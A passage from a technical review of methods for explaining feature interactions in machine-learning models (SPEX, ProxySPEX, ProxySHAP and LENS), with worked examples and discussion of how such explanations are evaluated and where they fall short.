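Multiplying a coefficient by −2 once for each member of the group gives the Banzhaf interaction, so "not, bad" gets 4 × 13/8 = 6.5. (An appendix table in *ProxySPEX* multiplies by −2 only once for every group, which is correct only for single features.) The squared coefficients, leaving out the one for the empty group, add up to the variance of the masked outputs. Each group therefore accounts for a definite share of R²:

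| Group | Fourier coefficient | Banzhaf interaction | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3/8 | – | – |
| was | −1/8 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| not | −9/8 | 2.25 | 31.8% |
| bad | −1/8 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| was, not | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| was, bad | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| not, bad | 13/8 | 6.5 | 66.3% |
| was, not, bad | −1/8 | 1 | 0.4% |

A surrogate with just the constant and the coefficients for "not" and "not, bad" has an R² of 0.98.

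Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all the outputs, which reduces noise. If each output has independent noise of *s*, each coefficient of the phrase has noise of *s*/√8, or 0.35*s*, however many words the group contains, while the dividend of "not, bad" has noise of 2*s*. Converting Fourier coefficients into dividends can increase the noise again, because the formula adds up the coefficients of all larger groups and multiplies by a power of two. Converting only a short list of coefficients limits this problem, because every coefficient left off the list is treated as exactly zero.

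A function can be sparse in its dividends but not in its Fourier coefficients, or the reverse. For example, a rule that adds 1 when ten features are all present has one nonzero dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of size 1/1,024. An XOR of ten features has many nonzero dividends but only one nonzero Fourier coefficient apart from the constant.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX takes a value function, a number of bins and an error tolerance as input. It generates all its masks in advance, so the model can process them in parallel.

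1. **Sort the coefficients into bins.** SPEX links the features to *b* random switches, and each mask is one setting of the switches. The 2ᵇ outputs give 2ᵇ bins, each the sum of many coefficients.
2. **Shift the masks.** SPEX repeats the runs with a chosen set of features reversed, so that a mask hides those it would have kept and keeps those it would have hidden. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the reversed features.
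3. **Decode the signs.** If one coefficient dominates a bin, the pattern of sign changes identifies its group.
4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX removes each identified coefficient from all the bins that contain it and tries to decode the rest again.

The output is a list of groups with their coefficients, which together form a surrogate.

We can follow one bin by hand. Suppose one switch controls "was" and "not" together and another controls "bad". The four masks give outputs of 0 with everything hidden, −1 for "was not", −3 for "bad" and 3 for the whole phrase. The bin for both switches is (0 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1.75, the sum of the coefficients for "not, bad" (13/8) and "was, bad" (1/8). Reversing one word at a time gives:

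| Reversed word | Value of the bin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.75 | – |
| was | 1.5 | same sign, so "was" is not in the group |
| not | −1.5 | opposite sign, so "not" is in the group |
| bad | −1.75 | opposite sign, so "bad" is in the group |

The group is "not, bad". Averaging the four values without their signs gives exactly 13/8 (1.625) because the contributions of "was, bad" cancel. The example uses all eight coalitions, so the method saves no computation on three words.

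Reversing one feature at a time would take 100 shifts for 100 features. SPEX needs only 40, because each shift reverses a set of features taken from a *BCH code*, an error-correcting code from digital communications. The code treats the group as a message and the signs as its check digits. Other coefficients in the bin can make some of the signs wrong, but Kang and colleagues proved that the basic decoder still finds the group if the number of wrong signs plus the size of the group is at most *t*. Their setting of *t* = 5 guarantees that the decoder finds a pair with up to three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is correct. A more flexible decoder also tries reversing the least certain signs.

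The number of runs is roughly

$$C \cdot 2^b \cdot t \cdot \log_2 n$$

where *C* is the number of independent sets of switches. The experiments used *C* = 3 and *b* = 8, which gives 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64, or about 25,500 runs, for 100 features. The actual number is 31,488, because codes come only in certain sizes and each set of masks also needs an unshifted version. At a tenth of a second per run, this takes 52 minutes. A thousand features take 43,008 runs, only 37% more.

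The bins also show why sparsity matters. If 100 large coefficients fall at random into 256 bins, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three sets. With 1,000 large coefficients, the chance of being alone in at least one set drops to 6%, which leaves the decoder few isolated coefficients to start from.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

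Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. The first was explaining the output of DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, with words as features. The other two were question-answering tasks that used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph, and the features were words. The table gives the average R² on new random masks. Its fifth column gives the score of the best regression that includes every group of features up to some order, where one was feasible.

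| Task | Features | SPEX | LIME | Regression on groups | Coefficients found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 209 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | – | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
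| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 79 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |

On short inputs, SPEX does about as well as regression. Its advantage is that it still works on inputs where regression on groups is impractical. But on the longer question-answering inputs, it leaves a third to a half of the variance unexplained. It also finds fewer coefficients as the reviews get longer. Long reviews probably don't have fewer interactions, so many of their interactions may be too weak for SPEX to decode.

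Kang and colleagues found that when there were few enough features to list all the groups, a Lasso regression on Fourier terms usually predicted masked outputs better than one on AND terms. They suggest that a refined version of SPEX would choose between this regression and the full search.

A second test hid the features that each surrogate ranked as most influential and measured how much the model's output changed. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX produced the largest change on DROP and HotpotQA and tied with pair-based methods on film reviews. On longer inputs, it beat all the single-feature methods.

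HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences that contain the answer. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched these labels better than those of third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, at every number of runs tested. In one case with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. The score is the share of each interaction's sentences that are labelled, averaged over the interactions, so a single labelled sentence gets the maximum score even if the others in its group are missing. The labels also mark what a person needs to answer the question, which may not be what the model used.

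The researchers repeated the simplified trolley problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever", and positive scores to the words around them. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched, and found a strong joint effect of "you haven't yet". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which fits the SPEX scores better than the SHAP scores, although most of the failures remained.

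SPEX also works on images. Kang and colleagues divided a photograph into 48 patches and explained why a vision-language model described it as "A dog playing with a basketball". Patches of the dog interacted positively with patches of the ball, while patches of different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, which suggests that they were redundant.

Researchers outside the group have also found sparse coefficients. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) used SPEX on a model that generates proteins, with 100,000 runs and groups of up to five features. Relatively few coefficients gave a high R², and most of the variance was at low orders. Each value summarised 64 samples, and averaging them tended to give a higher R² than taking the maximum, possibly because the maximum is noisier.

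### Large interactions usually contain smaller ones

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large language model. Butler and colleagues reduced the number in *ProxySPEX* by using another regularity, called *hierarchy*. When a group of features has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually have large ones too.

To measure this, they took the groups with the *k* largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each. The *direct subset rate* is the average share of the resulting subgroups whose coefficients are also among the *k* largest. In the three-word phrase, the three largest coefficients belong to "not, bad", "not" and the empty group. Removing "bad" from the pair leaves "not", which is among the three, but removing "not" leaves "bad", which isn't, so the pair scores 1/2. The other two groups each score 1, so the rate is 2.5/3, or 83%.

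The rate was above 80% on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions. Nearly all the feature groups with large coefficients could also be built up one feature at a time, with each intermediate group on the list. A stricter measure, which requires every subgroup to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list got longer.

The regularity is still useful for search, but these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that models build complex interactions out of simple ones. A single feature scores 100% whenever the empty group is on the list. If 60 of the 100 largest coefficients belonged to single features, an overall rate of 80% would require an average of only 50% among the larger groups. The coefficients also came from SPEX, whose decoder tolerates more errors for small groups. Finally, some hierarchy comes from the Fourier formula itself. A rule that adds 1 only when three features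 are all present has no dividends for smaller groups, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/8.

### How ProxySPEX works

Decision trees are good at finding hierarchical interactions. A tree first splits the masks by whether they keep one feature, then splits each branch by another, so it reaches a pair through one of its members. *Gradient-boosted trees* are a sequence of small trees in which each corrects the remaining error of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX uses them as follows:

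1. Draw masks at random, with every coalition equally likely, and run the model on each.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask, and choose their settings by cross-validation.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 gave nearly the same R² as the full list.
4. If it lowers the cross-validation error, fit the values of the selected coefficients again by regression on the masked outputs.

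The calculation in step 3 starts at the ends of the branches. At a split on feature *i*, each coefficient *F(S)* is the average of its values in the two branches, and *F(S* ∪ {*i*}*)* is half the difference (the value with *i* hidden minus the value with *i* kept). Take a tree that splits on "not" and then on "bad", and outputs 0 with neither word, −1 with "not", −3 with "bad" and 2.5 with both. In the branch without "not", the coefficient for "bad" is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. In the other branch, it is (−1 − 2.5)/2 = −1.75. The coefficient of "not, bad" is half the difference between these two values, or 1.625.

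Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 patches and words. The image model was CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. (The main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for question answering, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion.) For *n* features, they used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* model runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features.

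ProxySPEX's R² was about 15–25% higher than that of a Lasso fit to single features. The Lasso stopped improving as runs were added, and SPEX matched it only with larger numbers of runs. On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. In the removal test, the features ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than those selected by single-feature methods.

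The tenfold reduction in runs may not hold for every input length. At the highest budget tested, the same schedule would require about 80,000 runs for 1,000 features, nearly twice as many as SPEX. The schedule is a rule of thumb, however, so ProxySPEX may need fewer.

### ProxySHAP and the remaining error

The interactions that ProxySPEX reports belong to the trees, which may differ from the model. Thies and colleagues address this in ProxySHAP (2026) by splitting each score into two parts:

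$$\hat I(S) = I(S;\, \hat v) + \hat I(S;\, v - \hat v)$$

The first part is the exact interaction in the fitted trees $\hat v$. The second part uses SHAP-IQ's sampling formula to estimate the interaction in what the trees failed to predict.

ProxySHAP calculates the first part from the *leaves*, the ends of the branches. Each leaf requires some features to be present and others to be hidden, and it affects a group only if the path to it tests every member of that group. For the Shapley interaction index, a leaf with output *c* contributes

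$$\frac{(-1)^{u}\, c}{(p+q+1)\binom{p+q}{p}}$$

where *u* is the number of the group's members that the leaf requires to be hidden, and *p* and *q* are the numbers of other features that it requires to be present and hidden. In the small tree above, *p* and *q* are zero for the pair "not, bad", so the score is 0 + 1 + 3 + 2.5 = 6.5, which is correct. The score for "bad" alone is 0 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 0.25, but its true Shapley value is 1/3.

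Because the tree ignores "was", it is off by −0.5 for "not bad" and by +0.5 for the complete phrase. It is correct everywhere else. The exact Shapley value of "bad" in this error is 1/12, and adding that to the tree's value of 0.25 gives 1/3. In practice, ProxySHAP must estimate this correction from a sample. The largest error is 0.5, compared with 3 for the original outputs, so the bound on the sampling variance is 36 times smaller.

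The correction still gets noisier with more features and higher orders, and it can make the estimates worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of order *k*. In their tests, correcting pairwise Shapley interactions could help with up to 90 features given enough runs, but correcting those of triples made the estimates worse above 30 features even with many runs. ProxySHAP uses the same runs to fit the trees and estimate the correction. The variance theorem doesn't strictly cover this reuse, but splitting the runs between the two steps gave worse results.

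The comparison covered 54 datasets, usually with 30 explained cases each. ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most settings, often by orders of magnitude. With many runs, KernelSHAP-IQ was better for pairs on some datasets with about 30 features.

This benchmark favours tree-based methods. In 24 of the 54 datasets, including every one with more than 35 features, the model being explained is a set of boosted trees. Trees allow the true scores to be calculated on large inputs, but they are also the easiest models for another set of trees to copy. ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks with up to 35 features and on artificial functions with 70 and 90, so the result doesn't depend entirely on this advantage.

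The comparison with ProxySPEX is also limited because Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same default trees. This isolates the difference in how the methods calculate scores but leaves out ProxySPEX's own tuning. Their version of ProxySPEX kept enough coefficients to cover 95% of the sum of their squares. In the three-word phrase, this rule keeps only the constant, "not" and "not, bad". R² is still 0.98, but the Shapley values of "was" and "bad" both fall from 1/3 to 0. On the real datasets, ProxySPEX came closer to ProxySHAP as it kept more coefficients.

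For three datasets with 1,024 to 1,776 features, 2,000 shallow trees did much better than the default 100 deeper ones. The researchers also explained CLIP's scores for 200 image–text pairs with about 60 to 72 features each. ProxySHAP without the correction gave the best results in a test that inserted and deleted features in order of importance. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and brought no improvement.

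### Training images and attention heads

The same methods apply to anything an investigator can switch on and off. Butler and colleagues treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as features. The score was how strongly an image classifier preferred the correct class for one test image after training on a random half of those training images. Each run required training a new classifier, but earlier researchers had already published the results of 300,000 such runs.

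ProxySPEX found both redundant training images, often near-duplicates, and synergistic ones. In one example from the 2026 overview by Butler and colleagues, images of a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle jointly helped the classifier recognise a car. The researchers warn that their rule for separating the two kinds is imperfect, and one pair classified as synergistic consisted of redundant bird pictures. Training new classifiers without the selected images would be a more direct test than looking at them.

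In another study, Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features. They scored each selection of heads by the model's accuracy on 120 questions about American history with the other heads switched off. After 5,000 runs, which took about two and a half hours, they used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep. The reduced models did better on the 111 remaining questions than those chosen with a Lasso or by picking the best of 5,000 random selections. With only 111 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

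Heads in the first layers contributed mostly independently. In later layers, interactions accounted for more of the variation, mainly interactions between heads in the same layer.

Finding the most important heads may not require estimating interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the heads that a Llama model uses for mathematics, then switched off the top five to see how far its accuracy fell. A method that scores each head separately, with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original number of runs, so this doesn't show how well it would do with the original number. But the result suggests trying a single-feature method first when the goal is only to find a few important components.

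### When the assumptions fail

SPEX can fail when there are too many large coefficients, and ProxySPEX can fail even when there are only a few. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random groups of five features, in which smaller groups had no effect. Boosted trees predicted it poorly because no single feature changes the average output, so a tree has to make four splits with no apparent benefit before the fifth one helps. SPEX doesn't need smaller groups to have effects, but with *t* = 5 its basic decoder can identify a group of five only if every sign is correct.

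A user can detect many of these failures by measuring R² on masks that the method did not use. If R² is low, the listed interactions may not represent the model. If R² is no higher than that of a Lasso fitted to single features, the interactions add little to the prediction. Boosted trees can be fitted to the masks from a SPEX run, so comparing the two methods requires no further model runs. A much higher R² for SPEX would suggest that the model has interactions without smaller effects among the same features.

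R² gives the complete input almost no weight and can miss interactions that random masks rarely trigger. For example, only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten features in a given set. A useful second check is to compare the surrogate's prediction for the complete input with the model's known output. For "was not bad", the surrogate with an R² of 0.98 predicts 2.375, while the model outputs 3.

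## Testing whether interaction explanations are right and useful

A high R² on new masks shows that a list of interactions predicts the model's masked outputs. People who use the list to debug a model or review a loan application also need the interactions to hold for ordinary inputs and to help them make better decisions.

### Tests that reuse the masks

Besides R², researchers often use removal tests like the one Petsiuk and colleagues ran on RISE. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls this approach *pixel flipping* and notes that it has many variants.

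A good result on R² or pixel flipping shows that a method estimated the value function well and kept its important parts. Neither test can show that the value function reflects how the model treats natural inputs, because both use the same kind of masked input as the explanation. Suppose again that the sentiment model scores every incomplete version of "was not bad" one point too low, which inflates the joint dividend of the three words. An explanation that counts this masking error as an interaction has an R² of 1. The original dividends, which leave the error out, are off by one point on seven of the eight coalitions and have an R² of only 0.82.

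Pixel flipping has the same weakness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the drop in the model's output to both lost information and the unnatural appearance of images with isolated pixels missing. A steep curve may reflect either. The test also requires a ranking of single features, so it can't directly check the score of a pair.

### Rankings that change with the replacement

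Evaluators can remove the most influential features first, in which case the output should fall quickly, or the least influential first, in which case it should stay high. When features interact, the two versions can disagree. The table compares two rankings of the words in "was not bad", with the model's score before any removal and after each one:

| Ranking | Most influential first | Total | Least influential first | Total | Difference |
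|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, was | 3, −3, 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 2, −1, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| not, was, bad | 3, −3, −3, 0 | −3 | 3, −1, −1, 0 | 1 | 4 |

The second ranking does better when the most influential words are removed first, because its total is lower, but the first ranking does better when the least influential words are removed first, because its total is higher.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how common such disagreements are. They ranked several explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, which combined five kinds of replacement, four patch sizes and two versions of the ResNet50 network. They got 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most influential patches first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first. In one comparison of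 three methods across four set-ups, Integrated Gradients came first in two and last in two. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method win by choosing the set-up.

Blücher and colleagues compared ways of replacing image patches by removing patches at random and measuring how much confidence the network kept in its original prediction. Inpainting with a diffusion model preserved the most confidence. Patches from other photographs preserved little because, although each looked natural, they didn't match the rest of the image. The effect also depended on how the network was trained, as one ResNet50 lost confidence quickly when a constant colour replaced patches, while another had learned to ignore such patches.

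Their remedy is to subtract one curve's area from the other:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{least first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most first}}$$

A replacement that disrupts the network lowers both curves, and subtracting one curve from the other removes much of this shared effect. This measure, the *symmetric relevance gain*, produced only 7 rankings across the 40 set-ups, and they differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. This makes it harder to get a preferred ranking by choosing the set-up. But consistent rankings can still be wrong, since both curves are built from the network's outputs on masked inputs. In the three-word example, the difference is 4 for both rankings of the words, so the measure doesn't show whether "bad" matters more than "was".

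An explanation also has an advantage when the test replaces masked features the same way the explanation did. In a test that inpainted masked pixels from the surrounding ones, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same inpainting and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses no masks, scored 0.35. More than half of the lead over LRP therefore came from matching the test, although Shapley values outperformed LRP even without the match.

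### Tests on other kinds of input

Evaluators can get around this problem by retraining the model on images with pixels removed. In the ROAR benchmark, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses, they remove the top-ranked pixels from each image, train a new model and measure the drop in accuracy. A large drop shows that those pixels held information the others couldn't replace. However, the new model may use the images differently from the old one. If two features carry the same information, the new model can use the second when the first is removed, and an explanation that correctly identified the first gets a poor score.

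Another option is to make the altered images more realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the removed areas by inpainting and measures how far each explanation method beats a random ranking. The margin was at least 37% larger than with other removal tests for a binary classifier, and at least 13% larger for the VGG network. For a vision transformer, blurring and mean colours did about as well as inpainting.

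Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid removal altogether. They point out that black patches barely alter dark objects, so removal tests can favour explanations that overlook a dark-coloured dog. Their test looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to a set of features *S* that alters the predicted class:

$$\epsilon(S) = \min_{\delta}\, \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that } f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \text{ and } \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S$$

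If the features in *S* matter, a small change to them should be enough to change the prediction, while the remaining features should need a large one. Finding the smallest such change is intractable for neural networks, so Hsieh and colleagues use a standard attack that gives an upper bound on its size. The attack needs the model's gradients, and the inputs it finds to fool the network are hardly natural either.

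Evaluators can remove an object's parts cleanly in artificial images. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of synthetic birds for this purpose. An image of a bird without a beak is still a complete picture, so the change in output is easier to interpret than when a grey square covers the beak. Evaluators could measure the interaction between two parts in the same way, by removing each separately and then both together.

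### Functions with known interactions

Researchers can also write a formula, generate data from it, train a model on that data and check whether a method finds the formula's interactions. A good result shows that the method can recover interactions of that kind. But the test compares the explanation with the formula, and the trained model may have learned something else.

The benchmark answers can also be unreliable. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, checked ten functions that researchers often use as a benchmark, whose formulas contain 104 supposedly interacting feature pairs. For 40 of these pairs, the interaction's strength was less than 2% of the spread in the function's values. Almost all of the 40 came from splitting a larger interaction into pairs. Two pairs didn't interact at all over the range of the data, so a method that correctly leaves them out gets a lower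 score.

Gao and Sun also measured what share of the true pairs each method placed in its top 15, on these ten functions and two others. TreeSHAP-IQ found 87%, Archipelago 77%, SHAP-IQ 72% and Faith-Shap 56%. The methods ranked pairs over a whole dataset, so these results don't show which method best explains a single prediction.

### Replication in a second model

An interaction score can describe one model exactly and still reflect an accident of its training data. Gao and Sun developed *LENS* to find interactions that a second model also learns:

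1. Split the data into three parts. Train one model on the first part and another of the same kind on the second.
2. For a pair of features, try every combination of values on a grid. Keep the other features as they are in real rows and average the first model's predictions, which gives a table *F(a, b)*.
3. Subtract the effect of each feature alone: $r(a,b) = F(a,b) - \text{row mean} - \text{column mean} + \text{overall mean}$.
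4. Make the same table for the second model, using rows from the third part of the data, and calculate the share of the first pattern that it reproduces:

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_{a,b} r_1(a,b)\, r_2(a,b)}{\sum_{a,b} r_1(a,b)^2}$$

5. Keep the pair if the reproduced strength is significantly above a minimum, after correcting for the number of pairs.

The formula for θ assumes that all grid values have equal weight. If we average over phrases with and without "was", every cell of the step 3 table for "not" and "bad" is 1.625 or −1.625. The pair's Fourier coefficient also has magnitude 1.625.

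The minimum in step 5 is at least 2% of the spread of the model's predictions. Without this minimum, LENS would keep tiny patterns that both models share only because they use the same learning algorithm.

On French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. An analyst choosing terms for a new pricing formula should drop the age and region interaction, but someone investigating the first model should keep it, because that model uses the combination and customers could pay more as a result.

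On the ten benchmark functions, LENS with boosted trees found 91% of the pairs above 2% strength and no false ones. DIAMOND, a method that compares features with artificial copies, found 45%. The 2% cutoff could favor LENS because it matches LENS's own minimum, but LENS still found about twice as many pairs as DIAMOND with a 1% cutoff. One drawback is that each model trains on only a third of the data.

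An interaction can replicate across models even if it doesn't exist outside them. Gao and Sun added noisy copies of two interacting features, each correlated at 0.9 with its original. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs that involved copies. Both models had learned to use the same copies as substitutes for the originals, so the false pairs replicated. With neural networks, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

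*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit on ranking single features. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between models, so a stable ranking must misdescribe at least one of them. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked. The argument also seems to apply to interactions, since one model may combine a third feature with the first of the correlated features, and another model may combine it with the second.

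### Human labels and human decisions

Comparing an explanation with human annotations shows whether the model appears to use the same evidence as people, but it is a poor test of whether the explanation is correct. For example, LIME identified email-header words in the newsgroup post as evidence the classifier used. No annotator would mark those words, but listing them was useful because it exposed the classifier's mistake.

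A more direct test is whether explanations help people make decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared Shapley values from eight replacement rules, using five datasets covering maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud. Five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

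Depending on the replacement rule, the odds of a correct decision with an explanation were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These estimates are imprecise, and a moderate benefit remains possible, since the standard error for the rule with the highest value implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. The increase in confidence was clearer, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage people to rely on a model without improving their judgement.

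The usual technical tests did not predict what participants found helpful. The zero baseline, which participants found least clear, did best on the test that removes features. Another rule that takes replacements only from cases with a chosen range of outputs did best on the test that adds features and gave the most concentrated scores, but participants also found it confusing. Participants were also less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

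The study covers only single-feature scores, so it doesn't show whether showing interactions would have helped. One of its two model types, logistic regression, has no interactions on the logit scale. In a suitable test, reviewers would see the same cases with and without pair scores, using a model with strong interactions, and predict how its output would change after an edit.

### Different models with the same scores

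Some objections apply however accurately a method estimates its scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can be no better than guessing at how a model reacts to small changes in a feature. For example, a user might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise a loan applicant's chances.

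The theorem covers methods that satisfy the efficiency axiom and that, in a purely additive model, score each feature only by its own term. The user applies some rule to the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. If the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, then in the worst case

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Here sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour, and specificity is the chance of recognising the other. The two also add up to 1 when the guesses are made by coin flip.

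A feature's score compares the model's output at the input with its output at a distant baseline, so it contains no information about the slope at the input. For example, the one-feature models *f(x)* = *x* and *g(x)* = 3*x* − 2*x*² both go from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an input of 1, so the feature's score is 1 in both. But raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 increases *f* to 1.1 and lowers *g* to 0.88.

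Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The features in the image tests were single pixels, which may be too small for any of these methods.

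This objection also applies to interactions of continuous features. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the models *x*₁*x*₂ and (3*x*₁ − 2*x*₁²)*x*₂ have the same dividends: 1 for the pair and 0 for each feature. But when both inputs rise from 1 to 1.1, the interaction between these small changes is 0.01 in the first model and −0.012 in the second. Even the full list of dividends can't distinguish the two models, because it depends only on their outputs at the four combinations of input and baseline values.

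The objection is much weaker for words that an investigator can only keep or hide. The full list of dividends then gives the model's output for every possible deletion. But a short summary can still mislead. A small Shapley value doesn't mean that a feature has no effect, as the word "bad" showed, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

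Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. In their example, checking whether a model reacts to small changes in ten watermark pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Testing the effect of deleting two particular words takes only one extra run.

### Sets of features that guarantee a prediction

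Researchers who use formal logic raise another objection. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Their alternative is the *abductive explanation*, a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing this guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

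One of their examples has two binary features. The model outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1. If *x*₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 when *x*₂ = 1 and −1/2 when *x*₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), fixing *x*₁ guarantees the output, so *x*₂ is irrelevant. With hidden features averaged over 0 and 1, the scores are:

| Features kept | Average output | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | – |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1/4 |
| *x*₂ | 5/4 | 1/2 |
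| both | 1 | −1/2 |

The Shapley value of *x*₁ is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and that of *x*₂ is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so *x*₂ gets all the credit even though it is irrelevant.

Dividends solve half of this problem. They show that *x*₁ has an effect of its own, which its share of the interaction cancels in the Shapley value. But *x*₂ still has a dividend of 1/2, because learning that *x*₂ = 1 raises the expected output when *x*₁ is unknown. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the question is about average effects or about what guarantees the output. Létoffé and colleagues settle this by defining a score as misleading if it conflicts with their notion of relevance. But they are right that averages cannot establish a guarantee. If fixing *x*₁ left outputs of 0 and 2 equally likely, the average would still be 1.

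Their corrected scores are Shapley values of a different value function, which is 1 if the kept features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, *x*₁ gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0.

We can apply the same idea to "was not bad" by asking which words guarantee a positive score, whether or not the other words are present. "Not" and "bad" do so together, since the score is 2 without "was" and 3 with it. No single word or other pair does. The corrected scores are 1/2 for "not", 1/2 for "bad" and 0 for "was", while the ordinary Shapley values of "was" and "bad" are equal. The new function's dividends are 1 for the pair "not, bad" and 0 for every other group, so the method finds the interaction. However, it doesn't show how strong the effect is or that "bad" is negative by itself. The result also depends on what counts as the same prediction. If the score has to stay within half a point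 of 3, all three words are necessary.

Guarantees are hard to compute for complex models, so the tool *nuSHAP* checks them only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set of features counts as sufficient if all sampled inputs with the same values for those features have the same prediction. When there are many features, a few values may be enough to single out one input, and the set then passes only because the sample contains no other input with those values.

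Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets and reported essentially no correlation, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. Low overlap shows that the two tools measure different things, but it doesn't show which one is more useful.

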